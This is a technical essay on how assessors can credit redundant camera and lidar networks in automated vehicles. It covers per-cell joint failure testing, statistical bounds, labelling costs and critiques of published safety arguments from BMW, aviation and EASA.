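In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) restricted the domain of a simulated shunting locomotive in a Munich rail yard to one route and to sunny weather between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. They split the route into four micro-ODDs wherever the track layout changed. They represented obstacles as cubes on or beside the track instead of listing people, animals and debris, and increased the cubes' edge length in half-metre steps to 3 metres, roughly the dimensions of a freight wagon.

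In 56 runs, the locomotive stopped reliably for cubes on its track smaller than 2 metres, but it failed to detect the largest ones. The default settings of the software that groups laser reflections into objects caused the failure. A tester who assumed that the smallest obstacle was the hardest to detect would have run one test at half a metre and passed the system. The detector was neither redundant nor a neural network, so the study shows how dividing the domain into small cells exposes a weakness, but not how often two channels share a weakness.

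Small cells also make failure counts easier to interpret, since conditions vary less within each one, but the amount of data per cell falls quickly as cells shrink. Cao and colleagues divided the area around the vehicle into a grid and calculated the share of objects in each cell that at least one detector found, which they call joint coverage. One minus joint coverage is the joint failure rate, so their map is close to what an assessor would need. However, they required at least 30 objects per cell, and 30 objects without a joint miss show only that the joint failure rate is below about 10%.

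### The same demands for every channel

To count joint failures, the maker must run both networks on the same demands and compare each result with a reference that is independent of both. Disagreements between the networks reveal many single failures with little effort. But when both miss a pedestrian, they agree, so only a human labeller or another independent source can reveal the failure.

Without paired results, engineers have to assume how the failures overlap. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives an illustrative example. The framework supported the approval of BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road, which operates in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In the example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss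 zero, one and two pedestrians. The paper estimates each sensor's failure probability as (failures + 1) / (encounters + 2). If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is 11 in a million.

Testing the complete system to reach that estimate would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, so assuming independence reduces the data needed a hundredfold. If no two sensors missed the same pedestrian in the 1,000 encounters, the same formula applied to joint failures would give an estimate of only about one in 1,000. The further reduction to 11 in a million comes from the assumption. A correlation of 0.01 between each pair of sensors could make the true figure about six times higher than that. Werling and colleagues start by assuming independence, which they justify by the use of camera, lidar and radar, and later add shared influences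 to the model.

They also recommend recording the raw sensor data in each experiment, so that engineers can run new software on old recordings. A maker could then repeat the paired test of redundant channels after every update without driving again. The recordings lose their value as a test if developers also use them to improve the networks.

### Channels with different weak conditions

A maker can reduce the number of cells in which both networks are weak by choosing channels that struggle in different conditions. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend considering diversity as a way to divide the operating regime into areas with different types of difficulty. They tried this on a radio-controlled car, where one network decided whether the car was on a straight or in a corner and handed over to a specialist network for that situation. In early offline tests this worked significantly better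 than a single network, but the first network sometimes picked the wrong specialist. Redundant pedestrian detectors avoid this problem if both run all the time and either can make the vehicle brake.

The maker then has to check every cell, because channels whose strengths are complementary on average can still both be weak in a particular cell. Even if every cell passes, the protection may depend heavily on one channel. In the day-and-night example, both networks miss the same pedestrian 19 times in a million at night. If dirt disables the lidar, the stronger channel after dark, the vehicle misses 19 in 1,000, a thousand times the rate. Each channel covers the conditions where the other is weak, but neither has an equally good spare in the conditions where it is strong.

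Sensor health must therefore be part of the cell definition. If each sensor can be either clean or degraded, 200 cells become 800. Some faults are also hard to recognise. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* describes "synergistic" faults, in which an outside disturbance combines with wear or a misaligned sensor. The symptoms can look like ordinary scene clutter, so a detector designed for single faults may miss them.

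Complementary coverage is a property of particular trained versions, so updates can remove it. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that classifies computer traffic, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. However, of 170,603 test cases, it misclassified 784 that it had classified correctly before. If a camera network's new errors fell where the lidar is weak, they would become joint failures.

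### Searching for demands that defeat both channels

Random test demands mostly repeat easy cases. A search targets the hard ones, for instance by starting from a scene that one network gets wrong and changing the light, distance or angle until the other network fails too.

Engineers who vary one condition at a time can miss a condition that matters. Werling and colleagues show this with artificial data, generated from a formula so that they knew the right answer. They tested which of four conditions affect the distance at which a sensor detects a car partly blocking the lane: how far the car sticks out, its angle, rain, and the speed of the vehicle carrying the sensor. Changing one condition at a time in 100 runs identified only the speed and how far the car sticks out. Testing all 16 combinations of high and low values in 96 runs also identified the angle. The one-at-a-time test missed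 the angle because it varied it only at low speed, where it has no effect in the formula. At high speed, the effect is large.

A joint failure found in the search is a counterexample the maker has to deal with, perhaps by giving those conditions their own cell or removing them from the ODD. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence. Because the engineers chose the cases, the search doesn't give a failure rate, and they can't add its results to the count of random demands.

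### Modelling what the channels share

Engineers can also list the influences that affect more than one part of the system. In Werling and colleagues' examples, lidar and radar software can both have difficulty separating a stationary object from the background, and rain both shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery. They represent such links in a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a probability distribution for each variable. When a shared cause has distinct values, such as rain or no rain, they split the test data by that cause and estimate each channel's failure rate separately for each value. The weather example used the same method, multiplying the two channels' rates separately for rain and for clear weather.

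This uses test data efficiently, because single-channel results are enough once engineers have identified the cause. It also gives them a reason to keep factors that seem minor. Werling and colleagues advise including a weak factor if it affects several redundant channels, because it might still influence the overall risk.

Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent once the listed causes are fixed. A cause missing from the diagram breaks that condition. The team also concedes that it is difficult to estimate how strongly failures depend on one another when failures are rare. A maker can use a model to decide where to test both channels together, but an assessor should give credit for the paired test results, not for the model.

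### Cells without evidence

Where a cell has no paired tests, the assessor can use the better channel's own failure rate as an upper bound on the joint failure rate. This can add little to the bound for the whole domain. For example, if one demand in 1,000 falls in such cells, and the better channel fails on fewer than one in 1,000 of those, the cells add at most one joint failure per million demands.

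If nobody has tested either channel in a cell, the assessor would have to assume that both always fail there. When such cells contain one demand in 1,000, that assumption alone adds 1,000 joint failures per million demands, ten times a limit of one in 10,000. The maker would do better to remove these cells from the ODD until it has tested them, provided the vehicle can recognise them. Because each cell's share of demands can change, a cell without credit may become common, so the maker should monitor how often vehicles enter it.

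### What the tests cost

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the probability of joint failure per demand is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent demands without a joint failure. Showing this separately for each of 200 cells takes about 6 million demands. A limit of one in a million would take 100 times as many.

| Limit on joint failure in each cell | Demands per cell | Demands for 200 cells | Demands for 95% confidence in all 200 cells at once |
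|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 6 million | 17 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 600 million | 1.7 billion |

The last column accounts for cells that pass by chance. If all 200 cells had joint failure rates exactly at the limit, about ten would still pass a 95% test. To guard against this, the tester can divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the cells, which nearly triples the number of demands needed.

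Good channels can also fail the test. If the true joint failure rate in a cell is one in 100,000, a tenth of the looser limit, a test of 30,000 demands will contain at least one joint failure about a quarter of the time. Over 200 such cells, about 50 would fail. The tester could instead allow one joint failure per cell, which takes about 47,000 demands, or build better channels.

Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that labelling one image costs between about €0.78 (five minutes drawing simple boxes) and €22.50 (90 minutes fully outlining everything in the picture). At one image per demand, labelling 6 million demands would cost between about €5 million and €135 million, and labelling 600 million would cost between €465 million and €13.5 billion.

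The maker needs 6 million test demands for a result that still holds if the mix changes. It could bound the average alone with 30,000 demands drawn from the normal mix.

A maker could reduce the testing required by setting a looser limit for a cell when it can justify an upper bound on that cell's share of demands. Suppose a cell normally contains one demand in 1,000 and could not plausibly contain more than one in 100. With a joint failure limit of one in 1,000, the cell would contribute at most ten failures per million demands overall, and verifying that limit takes only 3,000 demands.

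### One cell that earns credit and one that does not

Here is how an assessor might treat two cells of the camera and lidar vehicle. The counts are invented, and the limit is one joint failure in 10,000 demands.

| | Dry road, full daylight | Wet road, low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Demands on which both networks ran | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Camera network failures | 30 | 30 |
| Lidar network failures | 30 | 30 |
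| Demands on which both failed | 0 | 12 |
| Upper limit on either network's failure rate (95% confidence) | 14 in 10,000 | 14 in 10,000 |
| Upper limit on joint failure (95% confidence) | 1 in 10,000 | 6.5 in 10,000 |

Each network's individual score is the same in both cells. On the dry road, the assessor can accept a joint failure rate about 14 times lower than the limit for one network. Two independent networks with these failure rates would fail together only about once in a million demands, but the test results don't support a reduction that large.

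If the networks failed independently, the expected number of joint failures on the wet road would be 0.03, so there would almost certainly have been none. There were twelve, so something affects both networks, perhaps glare in the camera combined with weak laser reflections from the wet surface. The second network still halves the failure rate that the assessor can accept as demonstrated, but that rate is above the limit for this cell. The maker could exclude low sun on wet roads, improve one network in those conditions and test again, or reduce the vehicle's speed enough that the networks have to detect pedestrians only at short range. The lower speed would create a new cell that needs its own test.

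Cao and colleagues' recordings show a similar contrast at far higher miss rates. The camera detector found most of the nearby objects that the lidar detector missed but few of the distant ones, so an assessor might give some credit for redundancy in the near band and almost none in the far one. The result depends on the pair of detectors, so credit for one pair does not carry over to another. Camera-only detections of pedestrians, for example, rose from 6.4% to 13.7% when the team replaced its weakest camera detector with its strongest.

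### A condition hidden inside a cell

The main objection to this method is that engineers define the cells by the conditions they thought of. A cell labelled "dry road, full daylight" may include steam from a street vent, or a condition nobody has identified yet, that causes both networks to fail.

Tests count joint failures whatever the cause, so they put an upper bound on how often an unlisted condition can occur and defeat both channels. At the rates in the earlier steam example, a test of 30,000 demands would contain 7.5 joint failures caused by steam on average, and the chance of seeing none is about one in 1,800. The maker would discover a problem in the cell before anyone knew that steam was the cause. Blurred cell boundaries matter less for the same reason, as long as the same rule assigns demands to cells in testing and in use. Testing each cell slightly beyond its edges covers small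 errors.

But the answer works only if the test demands in each cell represent those that the vehicle meets in use, because the guarantee holds when the mix of cells changes but not necessarily when conditions within a cell change. A condition that affects one demand in 100,000 and always makes both networks fail satisfies the limit of one in 10,000, and would most likely not appear in the test. If it later affects one demand in 100, the joint failure rate in that cell is 100 times the limit.

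The problem is worse in rare cells because collecting enough data from ordinary driving is expensive. If a cell contains one pedestrian encounter in 1,000, collecting 30,000 encounters in that cell takes 30 million pedestrian encounters overall, so a maker will want to stage them instead. In one of Werling and colleagues' examples, the team re-enacts a rare scenario 1,000 times on a test track and draws the conditions for each run from a distribution fitted to data from customers' cars. The listed conditions then occur in realistic proportions and combinations, but unlisted conditions, such as steam from a vent, don't occur because the team has no reason to stage them.

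Staging can also add conditions that real roads lack. When Bloomfield and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart indoors, its network often identified a panel printed with a picture of the back of a car as a bed, probably because of the blank space around the picture. We can be fairly confident about common cells, where ordinary driving supplies enough demands, but much less confident about rare ones, where the evidence comes from a track or a simulator. An assessor could therefore give full credit only for demands from real use, and partial or no credit for staged ones unless the maker has shown that both kinds produce similar joint failure rates in cells where it has plenty of each.

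### Published arguments and guidance

Several published safety arguments contain parts of this method. Werling and colleagues at BMW come closest. They identify hazard scenarios within the ODD, estimate how each sensor channel performs in each scenario, model the shared influences and simulate the remaining risk. Credit for redundancy therefore depends on the scenario, much as it would depend on the cell. The paper's examples are simplified, and the team warns that the numbers are not realistic. They derive joint failure from a model of the separate channels and set no minimum number of paired demands for each scenario.

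*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) argues that a system for reading airport signs can meet Design Assurance Level C, the middle of aviation's five levels of rigour. Two neural networks with different architectures, training software and data sets run in parallel, and a monitor compares their outputs. As evidence that the networks are dissimilar, the paper reports that the differences between their detections follow a normal distribution. This is weak evidence against joint failure, because if both networks misread a sign in the same way, the difference between them is zero and the monitor accepts the answer.

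*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a method in which an applicant first lists all the conditions in which the model will operate, with their expected proportions, and then calculates the probability of failure over the ODD. According to the paper, EASA considers such an estimate necessary but not sufficient. The method supplies the shares *w* in the formula above, but its result is an average for one learned component.

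Werling and colleagues write that ISO 21448 suggests translating a risk limit for the whole vehicle into performance that engineers can verify in each component, but is vague about how. They read ISO/PAS 8800, the newer document on AI in road vehicles, as assuming that this translation has already been done. For redundant channels, the translation includes deciding how much risk reduction to credit to the second channel.
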